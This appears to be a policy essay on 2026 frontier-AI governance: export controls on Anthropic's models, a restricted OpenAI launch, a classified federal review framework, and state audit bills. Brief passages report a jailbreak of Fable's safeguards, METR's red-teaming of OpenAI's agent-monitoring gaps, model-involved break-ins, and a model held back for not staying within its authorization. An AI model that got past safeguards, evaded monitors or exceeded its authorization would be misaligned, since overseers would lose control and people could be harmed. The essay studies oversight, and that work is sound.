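Two weeks later President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government had signed and that companies should have to accept the principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. A country that adopted his idea would turn a voluntary pledge into something close to a license.

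Macron spoke on November 23 at a summit in Barbados where UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks by the following year, with "independent, credible oversight" (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He did not say who would carry out the oversight or what they could inspect, and he leaves office at the end of December.

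### Alerts without inspectors

The United States and China have accepted one measure, a planned channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced it on September 25, three days after Trump's UN speech, and China confirmed it the next day. At the end of the summit, Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might be close to the most the relationship could allow (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

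Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this combination. A state that sends an alert chooses how to tell its rival that something has gone wrong, while a state that admits inspectors lets them decide where to look. Trump's remark about leading comes close to stating the theory, though he seemed more worried about losing a commercial and technological lead than about exposing a military weakness. But he also objects to anyone else controlling American AI, and a state with that objection would refuse even an inspection that revealed nothing. An offer of chip checks that disclosed only whether chips were in use would help to distinguish the two motives, but nobody is known to have made one.

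The alerts are also easy to accept because they don't yet require anything. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that neither government has said which incidents would trigger an alert or what information it would have to share. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sending a real alert could be damaging, because a government might have to admit that one of its companies' models had broken into the other country's computers.

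Warnings also came before inspections during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but did not agree to let inspectors into each other's missile bases until 1987.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. No U.S. federal law requires such reports, and California's go to a state office. Washington may therefore learn from a company's blog about incidents it has promised to warn Beijing about.

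## From April 2026: the US government restricts model releases

No federal law in 2026 required American developers to ask permission before releasing a model. In June, the Trump administration nevertheless used an export-control letter to force Anthropic to withdraw two models. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new flagship model to about 20 partners, and OpenAI did so. Both restrictions were over by July 9, but developers now have to consider what the government will tolerate before they launch a model.

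### From Mythos to an executive order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit serious software flaws. The company itself chose not to release the model publicly and gave it to about 50 organizations, later expanding access to about 200. OpenAI announced its own cyber model, and the two announcements reshaped the administration's approach to AI, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq. President Trump endorsed an AI "kill switch" in April, according to the Future of Life Institute.

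This was a sharp reversal. Trump had repealed President Biden's reporting requirement, and in October 2025 his AI adviser, David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favorable regulation. By early May 2026 officials were discussing a government review of models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release*. Some wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any such checkpoint would become a political tool, and noted that leading developers already gave models to CAISI voluntarily.

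The White House invited AI executives to a signing in late May and then abruptly postponed it, as Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, recounts. Earlier drafts had reportedly given the government 90 days with each model. Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2, with the period cut to 30 days. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* told officials to set up a voluntary process:

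1. Agencies write a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. Developers and officials together choose the partners that get early access.

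The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order did not specify how long a developer should then wait before selling the model to everyone else, or give criteria for choosing partners.

The order also said that nothing in its section on frontier models authorized a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because it invoked no statute. The clause left officials free to use their existing powers under other laws. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observed that the order ruled out a mandatory system while building what such a system would need most, a government test of when a model becomes dangerous.

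The industry's first response was mild. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the "voluntary and phased approach", and frontier developers said little, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

### The export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Ten days later, on the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

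Export-control law lets the department require a license before a company sends sensitive goods or technology abroad. Two features of the law allowed the department to shut down a model with a single letter. The "deemed export" rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. An "is informed" letter lets the department impose a license requirement on a single company, privately and with immediate effect. The department had often used such letters to stop sales of chipmaking technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

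The letter therefore imposed a license requirement. The requirement formally covered only foreign access, but in practice Anthropic could not sell the models to Americans either.

The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two main problems. First, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreigners. Second, a customer who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

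The department's best reply would be that customers can collect enough answers to train a rival model, a practice called distillation, so access does give away the technology. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because engineers can also reverse-engineer ordinary software from its machine-readable form with enough effort, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that form. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order. Anthropic complied with the order and negotiated.

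### How dangerous was Fable?

Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. A trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials feared Chinese or Russian military and intelligence agencies would misuse such models, and that the director of the CIA compared the most advanced ones to nuclear weapons.

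Anthropic disputed almost all of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic argued that if officials applied the same standard to everyone, no frontier developer could release anything.

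Outsiders could not tell from these accounts how serious the jailbreak was. The government's general worry was reasonable, since Anthropic had kept the first Mythos from the public for similar reasons and admitted that somebody would probably find a way to defeat Fable's safeguards broadly. But the same is true of every company's safeguards, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

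The government's motives were harder to judge because its target was Anthropic. In February the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had labeled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls. Adam Conner is one of the administration's strongest critics on this subject, but in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* he accepts that another administration might have done the same.

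The department let more than 100 approved companies use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted all the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had added safeguards against the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose the controls. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick said publicly the government had been ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. His statement gave other developers little idea of what they would have to do. No statute required these commitments. Anthropic accepted what amounts to a reporting duty, with no published definition or deadline, to get the controls lifted.

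Rasser (2026) argued in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government had no standard way to assess a model and no remedy milder than emergency controls or private pressure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing, because the decision was arbitrary and came only after customers had started to depend on the model.

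### The restricted launch of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models, led by the flagship Sol, to the public on June 26. It had shown them to officials beforehand, and at their request it first released them to a small group of partners. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reported that there were 20. Press reports described the partners as government-approved, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. It added that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

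On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI's general release, which followed the next day. The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Sam Altman, who had earlier said the process wasn't quite "optimal", now called it "very productive".

| Model | What limited access | Who could use it | End of the restriction |
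|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos (April) | Anthropic's own decision | About 50 organizations, then about 200 | Not a government restriction |
| Mythos 5 | Export-control letter, June 12 | Nobody, then over 100 companies from June 26 | June 30 |
| Fable 5 | Export-control letter, June 12 | Nobody | June 30; back on sale July 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Government request, June 26 | About 20 partners | July 9 |

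Officials made the request to OpenAI without any known legal order. Conner thinks the company complied because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and the timing makes that plausible. OpenAI may also have shared some of the officials' concerns, or wanted to protect its business with the Pentagon. But a company that expects an export-control letter if it refuses will treat a request much like an order, so de facto licensing can work even under an executive order that disclaims licensing.

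### Executives ask for rules

Wealthy technology investors had donated heavily to Trump's 2024 campaign because they expected him to leave AI alone. By late June, executives at frontier companies were telling Politico that his improvised controls were more damaging than anything Biden had proposed, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). One executive called the result "a de facto European-style licensing regime", although Europe's AI Act lets developers release models without approval. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association saw "a real need for a formal process" and said companies were preparing to push jointly for one, through an executive order or a law.

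An adviser to several frontier developers said the companies were "walking on eggshells" because they feared that lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. Most of their complaints were anonymous. Altman's July praise for the process is therefore weak evidence that he liked it. However, American companies, unlike Chinese ones, can still complain to reporters and take the government to court.

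Uncertainty may have bothered the companies more than delay. Fable was unavailable for 18 days and OpenAI's launch was restricted for 13, both shorter than the 30-day review that a major trade group had just welcomed. If delay alone were the problem, the 30-day review should have drawn stronger complaints. The comparison is imperfect, since pulling a product from hundreds of millions of users does more harm than holding back one that nobody has bought yet. But a company can plan around a 30-day review, while in June neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew when its restriction would end or what would end it.

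Dean Ball made this argument at length in *What Should Be Done*, published in late June in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. Ball had helped write the Trump administration's AI strategy and was about to join OpenAI as head of strategic futures, starting July 6. He disclosed the new job and said the views were his own.

Ball considered the government's security concerns legitimate, but said nobody, including the officials who would grant permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He blamed this partly on a lack of expertise. The government had hired a new CAISI director with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic, then fired him within days, and the center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

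He also explained why delay hurts developers so much. A company earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay shortens its best sales period. Companies are also building data centers on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, not to 100 approved firms. And developers improve safeguards by watching how people use a model, which they can't do while it is withheld.

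Ball predicted that without a safety standard, the government would refuse every request for a broad release. He was too pessimistic, as OpenAI's request was approved within two weeks although no standard had been published. But the approval doesn't weaken his main complaint, because nobody outside the negotiations could tell why officials had changed their minds.

He proposed that the government certify private auditors to examine whole companies rather than individual models. His future employer wanted something similar, but he had already been making the case for about 18 months, so the job offer probably doesn't explain his proposal.

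### OpenAI's plan for tests without a veto

OpenAI described its preferred oversight system on the day Trump signed his order. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (OpenAI, 2026) proposes that Congress require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center has enough staff and expertise. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, and would then recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

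However, CAISI could not approve or block a release. Congress would also set a deadline for the evaluation. If CAISI missed it for any reason, such as a shortage of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. The paper does not suggest how long CAISI should have.

In other respects, the plan goes further than California's law. It includes yearly independent compliance audits and regular outside assessments of security, internal use and progress toward AI that improves itself. Federal agencies could use only frontier models that had undergone a recognized safety evaluation. In return, Congress would override state laws on the same risks.

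The plan requires incident reports only for deployed models, so it might not have covered much of the Hugging Face break-in a month later, in which an unreleased model played the main part.

In its commentary on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology concluded that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory". A developer that disagreed with CAISI could go ahead and face only bad publicity and possible lawsuits. That might be enough for most risks, but a lawsuit can't undo a biological attack. The institute did see a legitimate reason to deny CAISI a veto, since a single official could use one to censor a company's product. It worried more about the deadline, because developers would get automatic permission if CAISI missed it, and the rule would therefore bind them least when CAISI was busiest. It suggested a short extension instead. CAISI's operating budget is $15 million a year,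 according to Axios, while the Institute for Progress estimates that it needs $84 million for the work that Trump's AI strategy assigns to it.

It also warned that Congress could override state laws immediately, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests, and neither system would be working in the meantime.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz liked the plan more than he had expected, but in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* he doubted that million-dollar fines would change such companies' behavior. He also feared that once the states had lost their own rules, the federal government would enforce its rules selectively or not at all. Ball thought the plan was reasonable. He said open testing by a civilian agency was the way to avoid a licensing system, and that classified testing risked creating one.

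### Control itself, or control without rules?

Anthropic, by contrast, supported a government veto. On about June 10 it proposed a testing system modeled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the system to include outside assessments and protection against political favoritism. On the night it lost Fable, the company again said that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

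Anthropic seems to object to government control without published criteria, rather than to control itself. It kept supporting a government veto even after officials had used something like one against it. This is stronger evidence that it accepts such control than OpenAI's and Microsoft's support for licensing in 2023, when neither had lost a product that way. OpenAI's plan suggests that it objects to the veto itself, because it wanted to keep the final decision even with written procedures, a civilian evaluator and a fixed deadline. OpenAI published the plan before the government restricted Sol, so it was not reacting to that restriction.

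Better rules would therefore probably have satisfied much of the industry in June, but not all of it. Lekas and the anonymous executives asked for a formal process without saying whether it should include a veto, and some of them would probably have objected to one in a bill. Anthropic's position also wouldn't be fully tested until a fair process blocked one of its own models.

### A framework that few can read

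In early August the administration introduced the formal process that companies wanted, but did not publish it. In mid-July CNBC had reported that officials were starting to decide which companies and agencies could use new models, a choice that developers had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied approving releases and said that testing was voluntary. In late July it was still unclear which models the process would cover and whether companies could refuse in practice (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

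Most of what the public knows about the final version comes from leaks to Axios, which Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes. The framework covers advanced closed models and exempts open ones. Officials examine a model in a secure environment for 30 days, while the developer's employees can make only limited use of it. The tests and the framework are classified, and participation is still formally voluntary.

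The exemption will please companies that publish their models, but it fits poorly with the security case, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that by September the large developers had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Keeping it secret gives established companies an advantage that Stigler would recognize, because a newcomer can't prepare for a test it isn't allowed to read.

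Conner warned that secrecy would also make abuse easy. A president could delay one company's model and approve a competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election, and the public might never find out. He wants Congress to allow only temporary restrictions, with disclosure and a right to go to court. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would write an approval requirement into law, but Congress has not passed it.

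The framework was still secret on October 13, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, treated de facto licensing as the current system. He asked whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, it could interfere with testing by the UK AI Security Institute.

Recent launches have looked more normal. OpenAI opened GPT-6.2 Astra to paying customers on November 17, the day it announced the model (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions no government approval, but it reports that OpenAI had held back the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorization. Officials may have reviewed GPT-6.2 Astra in private for 30 days or not at all, and the public cannot tell which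 because the framework is classified.

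## 2026: outside audits in Illinois and independent evaluations in Massachusetts

While Washington improvised controls on model releases, two states considered how closely outsiders should check developers. With support from OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois enacted the yearly audits that legislators in California and New York had removed from their bills in 2025. The Massachusetts Senate then passed a bill requiring both yearly audits and regular independent evaluations of how dangerous the models are. Anthropic supported the bill, but OpenAI and Google opposed it. The Illinois law and the Massachusetts bill cover the same companies and share much of their wording, so comparing them helps show which kind of scrutiny OpenAI opposes.

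### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois lawmakers announced Senate Bill 315 on May 13, 2026, and the state Senate passed it 52 to 5 the following week, Shaw Local reported. The House passed it 110 to 0 on May 27, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). California's SB 1047 took more than six months to get that far. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill on July 6.

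Most of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* follows California's SB 53, including its narrow definition of a reportable incident. Developers have 72 hours to report such an incident, as in New York, or 24 hours in an emergency.

The main addition is a yearly audit. The auditor decides whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with the rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, and describes any material deviations. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. State officials receive the same kind of redacted report as the public, and the act gives them no clear right to the full version. The duty to report incidents is in a different section from the one the auditor checks, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a procedure for incidents without having to check whether it reported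 them.

A company that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois will accept federal incident reporting in place of its own only if the federal rule also requires outside audits at least roughly as strict as the state's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI described it as part of an effort to build a national standard, state by state, that would cover only the most capable models and the worst harms. This was a change from 2024, when OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which included a similar audit but also a duty of care and the liability that came with it. Anthropic had asked for some of the May amendments, which moved the start of the audits from 2027 to 2028 and protected proprietary information. The amendments also clarified who could be an auditor, after the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that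 nothing in the earlier text would stop his next-door neighbor from conducting the audits.

Trade groups focused their opposition on the audit requirement. NetChoice's *Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (Fields, 2026) asked legislators to reject the bill or at least remove the audits. After the bill passed, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* called the requirement impossible to meet because the standards and certifying bodies did not exist. CCIA's *Veto Request Illinois SB 315* (2026) raised practical concerns about the same provision. The Consumer Technology Association's *Letter to Senator Edly-Allen on SB 315* argued that there were too few qualified auditors. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple, Amazon and Andreessen Horowitz, also asked legislators to vote no. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, objected that companies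 would have to expose sensitive systems, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*.

The shortage of auditors is real, and academics with no commercial interest in audits had pointed it out years earlier. But the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied in *Show Your Work* that developers and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would create demand for auditors. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that will have to hire these auditors, also endorsed the bill. This suggests they think the audits are possible, since they would otherwise be risking millions in penalties.

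Companies with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to hire an auditor, so the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups, had a weaker case. Its director, Jeremy Kudon, told legislators that audits were an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. He argued more convincingly that $500 million would soon not seem like much money in AI, so the audits might eventually reach companies that legislators did not have in mind. He also complained that Illinois had broken an understanding that the first three states would use the same framework. OpenAI made much the same complaint about Massachusetts three months later, but it supported Illinois despite the difference.

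### Massachusetts asks how dangerous the models are

The Massachusetts rules are a small part of a 337-page economic development bill that also covers zoning and electric bikes. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal contained no AI safeguards. In mid-July a Senate committee added safety frameworks, disclosure and incident reporting, but left a commission to consider whether to require audits, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights*. On July 23 Senator Rush offered the amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) to require both audits and independent evaluations. The Senate passed the whole package within a day, about a week after the committee had left audits to a commission, so there was little time for public argument.

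A bill in the Massachusetts Legislature would require a large developer to publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover the models the developer offers to others and any internal model that is materially more capable. An outside evaluator would then independently assess each catastrophic risk. The risks are that a model gives expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commits cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The harm thresholds of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are practically the same as California's. The evaluator would also examine how far the models could automate AI research, since that might make the other risks harder to monitor.

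The developer would have to give the evaluator its most capable models and unredacted documents, and answer relevant questions. In its report, the evaluator would state whether it disagreed with the developer's view of the risks and whether the developer had redacted too much. The evaluator would publish the report within 30 days of delivering it, although the developer could redact trade secrets and security details.

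Evaluations would take place at least once every 120 days, or about three times a year. The developer must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report, which could raise the number to about four. If it publishes a report every 180 days, the evaluations that follow two successive reports would start at least 150 days apart, so another would be needed between them to meet the 120-day limit. Publishing a report every 120 days instead would bring the number back to three.

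Massachusetts could not use the findings to stop a release or halt development. It is also unclear whether the state could penalize a company for refusing an evaluation. Illinois lists failure to hold an audit as a violation, but the Massachusetts penalty clause covers only documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. Legislators wrote that clause before they added the evaluations. The attorney general might argue that a company with no evaluation had failed to publish the required link to one. The developer would choose its own evaluator, and would pay for the work unless the state found other money.

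The House rejected the Senate's changes. On July 30 the two chambers appointed a six-member conference committee to negotiate a compromise, according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (2026). One member, Barry Finegold, steered the bill through the Senate and called its AI rules "commonsense guardrails". The committee was still negotiating in mid-November with no sign of urgency, according to NEPM's *Pre-holiday crunch* (2026). It has until January 5, 2027, when the session ends. At the end of November, 13 bills remained in such committees, according to Boston 25 News' *Mass. senator says Beacon Hill ‘paralysis’ is delaying energy affordability bill* (2026). If the AI provisions survive, Healey would still have to sign them.

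The timetable needs work in any case. The Senate set audits and evaluations to start on January 1, 2027, four days before the deadline for agreeing on the bill. The attorney general would have a year to publish standards for evaluators, so developers would have to choose evaluators before knowing who was qualified. The first evaluation could also be due before the first risk report that the evaluator is supposed to review. The trade groups' complaint about missing auditors and standards was weak against a 2028 deadline, but it would be a good one here.

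### Car inspections and delayed defenses

Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windshield wipers. He told Bloomberg's Greg Ryan that the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warned that the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people against the risks legislators fear (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

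Comparing the Illinois audit to a car inspection makes the audit sound more rigorous than it is. A state inspector examines the car against a standard the driver didn't write. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company has followed its own framework and made the disclosures the law requires, and the act does not require anyone to test a model. That is closer to checking whether a car's owner has kept to a maintenance schedule the owner wrote. The Massachusetts evaluator is more like the inspector, because they would examine the models themselves.

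An evaluation also does not take a model out of service, since testers and customers can use it at the same time. "Dismantling" could describe white-box testing, but the bill does not say how deep access must go. It provides for whatever access is "reasonably necessary", which a developer and an evaluator might interpret differently.

However, Fowler has a point about the burden. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimated for their lowest level of audit, four audits a year would cost $1.2 million to $2.4 million, less than half a percent of revenue for the smallest company the law would cover. Covering several models or testing more deeply would cost more, but the demand on staff time would probably be a bigger burden than the price. If each evaluation took three months and a new one began every four months, outsiders would be working in the company for most of the year, and the staff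 who know the models best would spend much of that time answering their questions.

The claim about delay is harder to support from the text. The evaluations follow a calendar and are not tied to releases, so a developer could launch a defensive tool before, during or after one. The only document due by release day is a transparency report, which Illinois also requires.

The Massachusetts bill could still delay a release indirectly. Working with evaluators could keep engineers from finishing a product, and executives might hold back a launch if they expected a damaging report the following week or worried that plaintiffs could quote it in court. These delays are plausible, but they depend on the company's own choices, and OpenAI is not known to have estimated them. In June, OpenAI had itself proposed that Congress require CAISI to test the most capable models before release, which would delay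 a cybersecurity model much more directly than anything in the Massachusetts bill.

### What divides the two bills

OpenAI wrote to the conference committee and to Finegold on August 18 and 19, urging Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Its position on the two texts rules out some explanations.

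| Provision | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Companies subject to outside scrutiny | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same |
| Compliance audit | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from 2027 |
| Outside evaluation of danger | None | At least every 120 days |
| Outsider's yardstick | The developer's own framework and the disclosure rules | For evaluations, the evaluator's own judgment of each risk |
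| Who publishes the outsider's report | Developer | Evaluator, for evaluations; developer, for audits |
| Access to the models themselves | Not mentioned | Required for evaluations |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Theft of weights that hurts nobody | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | The same |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

OpenAI supported one bill and opposed the other, and the features they share can't explain why. It accepted the penalties and an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents. Neither bill contains a veto, so that can't be the reason either.

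Frequency, which Fowler mentioned, may be part of the answer, but if it were the whole answer, OpenAI could have asked for yearly evaluations instead of none. The independent standard seems more important. In Illinois the auditor works from the developer's own definition of what counts as dangerous, set in advance, whereas in Massachusetts an outside evaluator could conclude that a model is more dangerous than the company has admitted. The right to publish makes such a conclusion much more damaging, since customers, journalists and plaintiffs could all read it in the evaluator's words. This fits the explanation that companies fear losing control, though here the company would keep control of the model's release and lose control of its public assessment.

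OpenAI's stated reason was consistency. Fowler told Bloomberg that inconsistent rules don't make anyone safer: "It just means confusion." But Illinois, with OpenAI's support, had just made state law less consistent by adding audits. The company may have seen Illinois as the last step toward a common standard and Massachusetts as the start of a competition between states to be strictest. If so, it might have opposed any further addition, even one it could easily accept. Jon Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had warned in May that laws like the Illinois one might "get locked in as the long-term norm", and asking every other state to copy Illinois would have that effect.

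Offering OpenAI one independent evaluation a year, published by the evaluator, would help to distinguish these motives. Acceptance would suggest that the company had objected to the frequency of evaluations, while a refusal would point to publication if OpenAI then accepted evaluations whose results went only to the attorney general. Nobody is known to have made either offer. Less is public about Google's reasons. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarizes a report by The Information, lists Google as an opponent.

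Incident reporting hardly figures in the dispute. Fowler's published complaints were about the evaluations, even though Massachusetts' definition of an incident is much wider than Illinois'. It covers any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, and any loss of control that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that month would fit this definition more easily than California's or Illinois'.

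### What Anthropic might gain

Ryan reported that Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company has argued for stricter state laws while there is no federal standard. It also competes with the two companies that oppose the bill, so its support needs the same scrutiny as their objections.

Anthropic is unlikely to be motivated by raising costs for OpenAI and Google, because both could pay for evaluations as easily as it could. The expense would be a greater burden for a company that had only just passed $500 million in revenue. Anthropic is more likely to gain in reputation, since it sells itself partly on safety. If it expects evaluators to judge its models less dangerous or better protected than its competitors', published comparisons would be good advertising. As with SB 53, it may also have less new work to do than its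 competitors.

Supporting the Massachusetts bill could hurt Anthropic. The company had its own break-ins involving Claude models to explain this summer, and an evaluator would be free to publish the opinion that it had underestimated a risk. Its support is also consistent with what it told California in 2024, when it had no comparable bill to gain from. Its main objection then was to the state enforcing particular precautions before any harm occurred. The Massachusetts evaluators would give opinions without imposing precautions, and an unfavorable opinion would carry no fine. Anthropic has both commercial and principled reasons to support the bill, so its support doesn't show which matter more to it. Its reaction to a harsh published evaluation of one of its own models would be better evidence.

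### Outsiders inside OpenAI

Until such laws take effect, outside evaluators mostly need a company's invitation to access its internal systems. In 2026, OpenAI gave two researchers, one from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, three weeks of deep access to test how it monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) found gaps in the monitoring system as it stood on July 21. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published the same month, OpenAI described monitoring that now covers all reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) and all evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

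This was more intrusive than an Illinois audit has to be, and METR published criticism of OpenAI, which had given it access. So OpenAI doesn't object to every independent judgment of its safety work. But under an agreement, a developer can choose what is evaluated and when, and doesn't have to repeat the evaluation four months later. The Massachusetts bill would take away much of that choice.

On October 9, about two weeks before METR's report appeared, OpenAI announced that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press.

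The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had heard that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, all three wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged employees from openly disagreeing about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to inform an evaluator can still share something that a confidentiality rule forbids. A company also has legitimate secrets that it must keep from evaluators, such as model weights and customers' data. METR published its criticism, which is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI wanted to bury the findings. But employees who saw three colleagues lose their jobs may be more guarded with evaluators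 in the future, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

State law gives limited protection to employees who talk to outside evaluators. The whistleblower section of the Illinois act protects safety staff who take certain concerns to state or federal officials or to people with authority inside the company, but it does not list outside evaluators. The Massachusetts bill copies that list but would also forbid a developer to discriminate against "any person that has made a disclosure under this chapter". It is unclear whether a court would apply those words to an employee who answered an evaluator's questions. The bill would require the company to give evaluators reasonable answers but would let it decide which employees may give them.

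## July to December 2026: federal bills and the White House accord

No federal law covered frontier models when Illinois and Massachusetts took up audits and evaluations. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in the House in July 2026, would license the organizations that evaluate models, and the MONITOR Act, proposed in the Senate in December, would license the models. Neither has passed. The main new federal measure is a voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed in September.

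### What the break-ins changed

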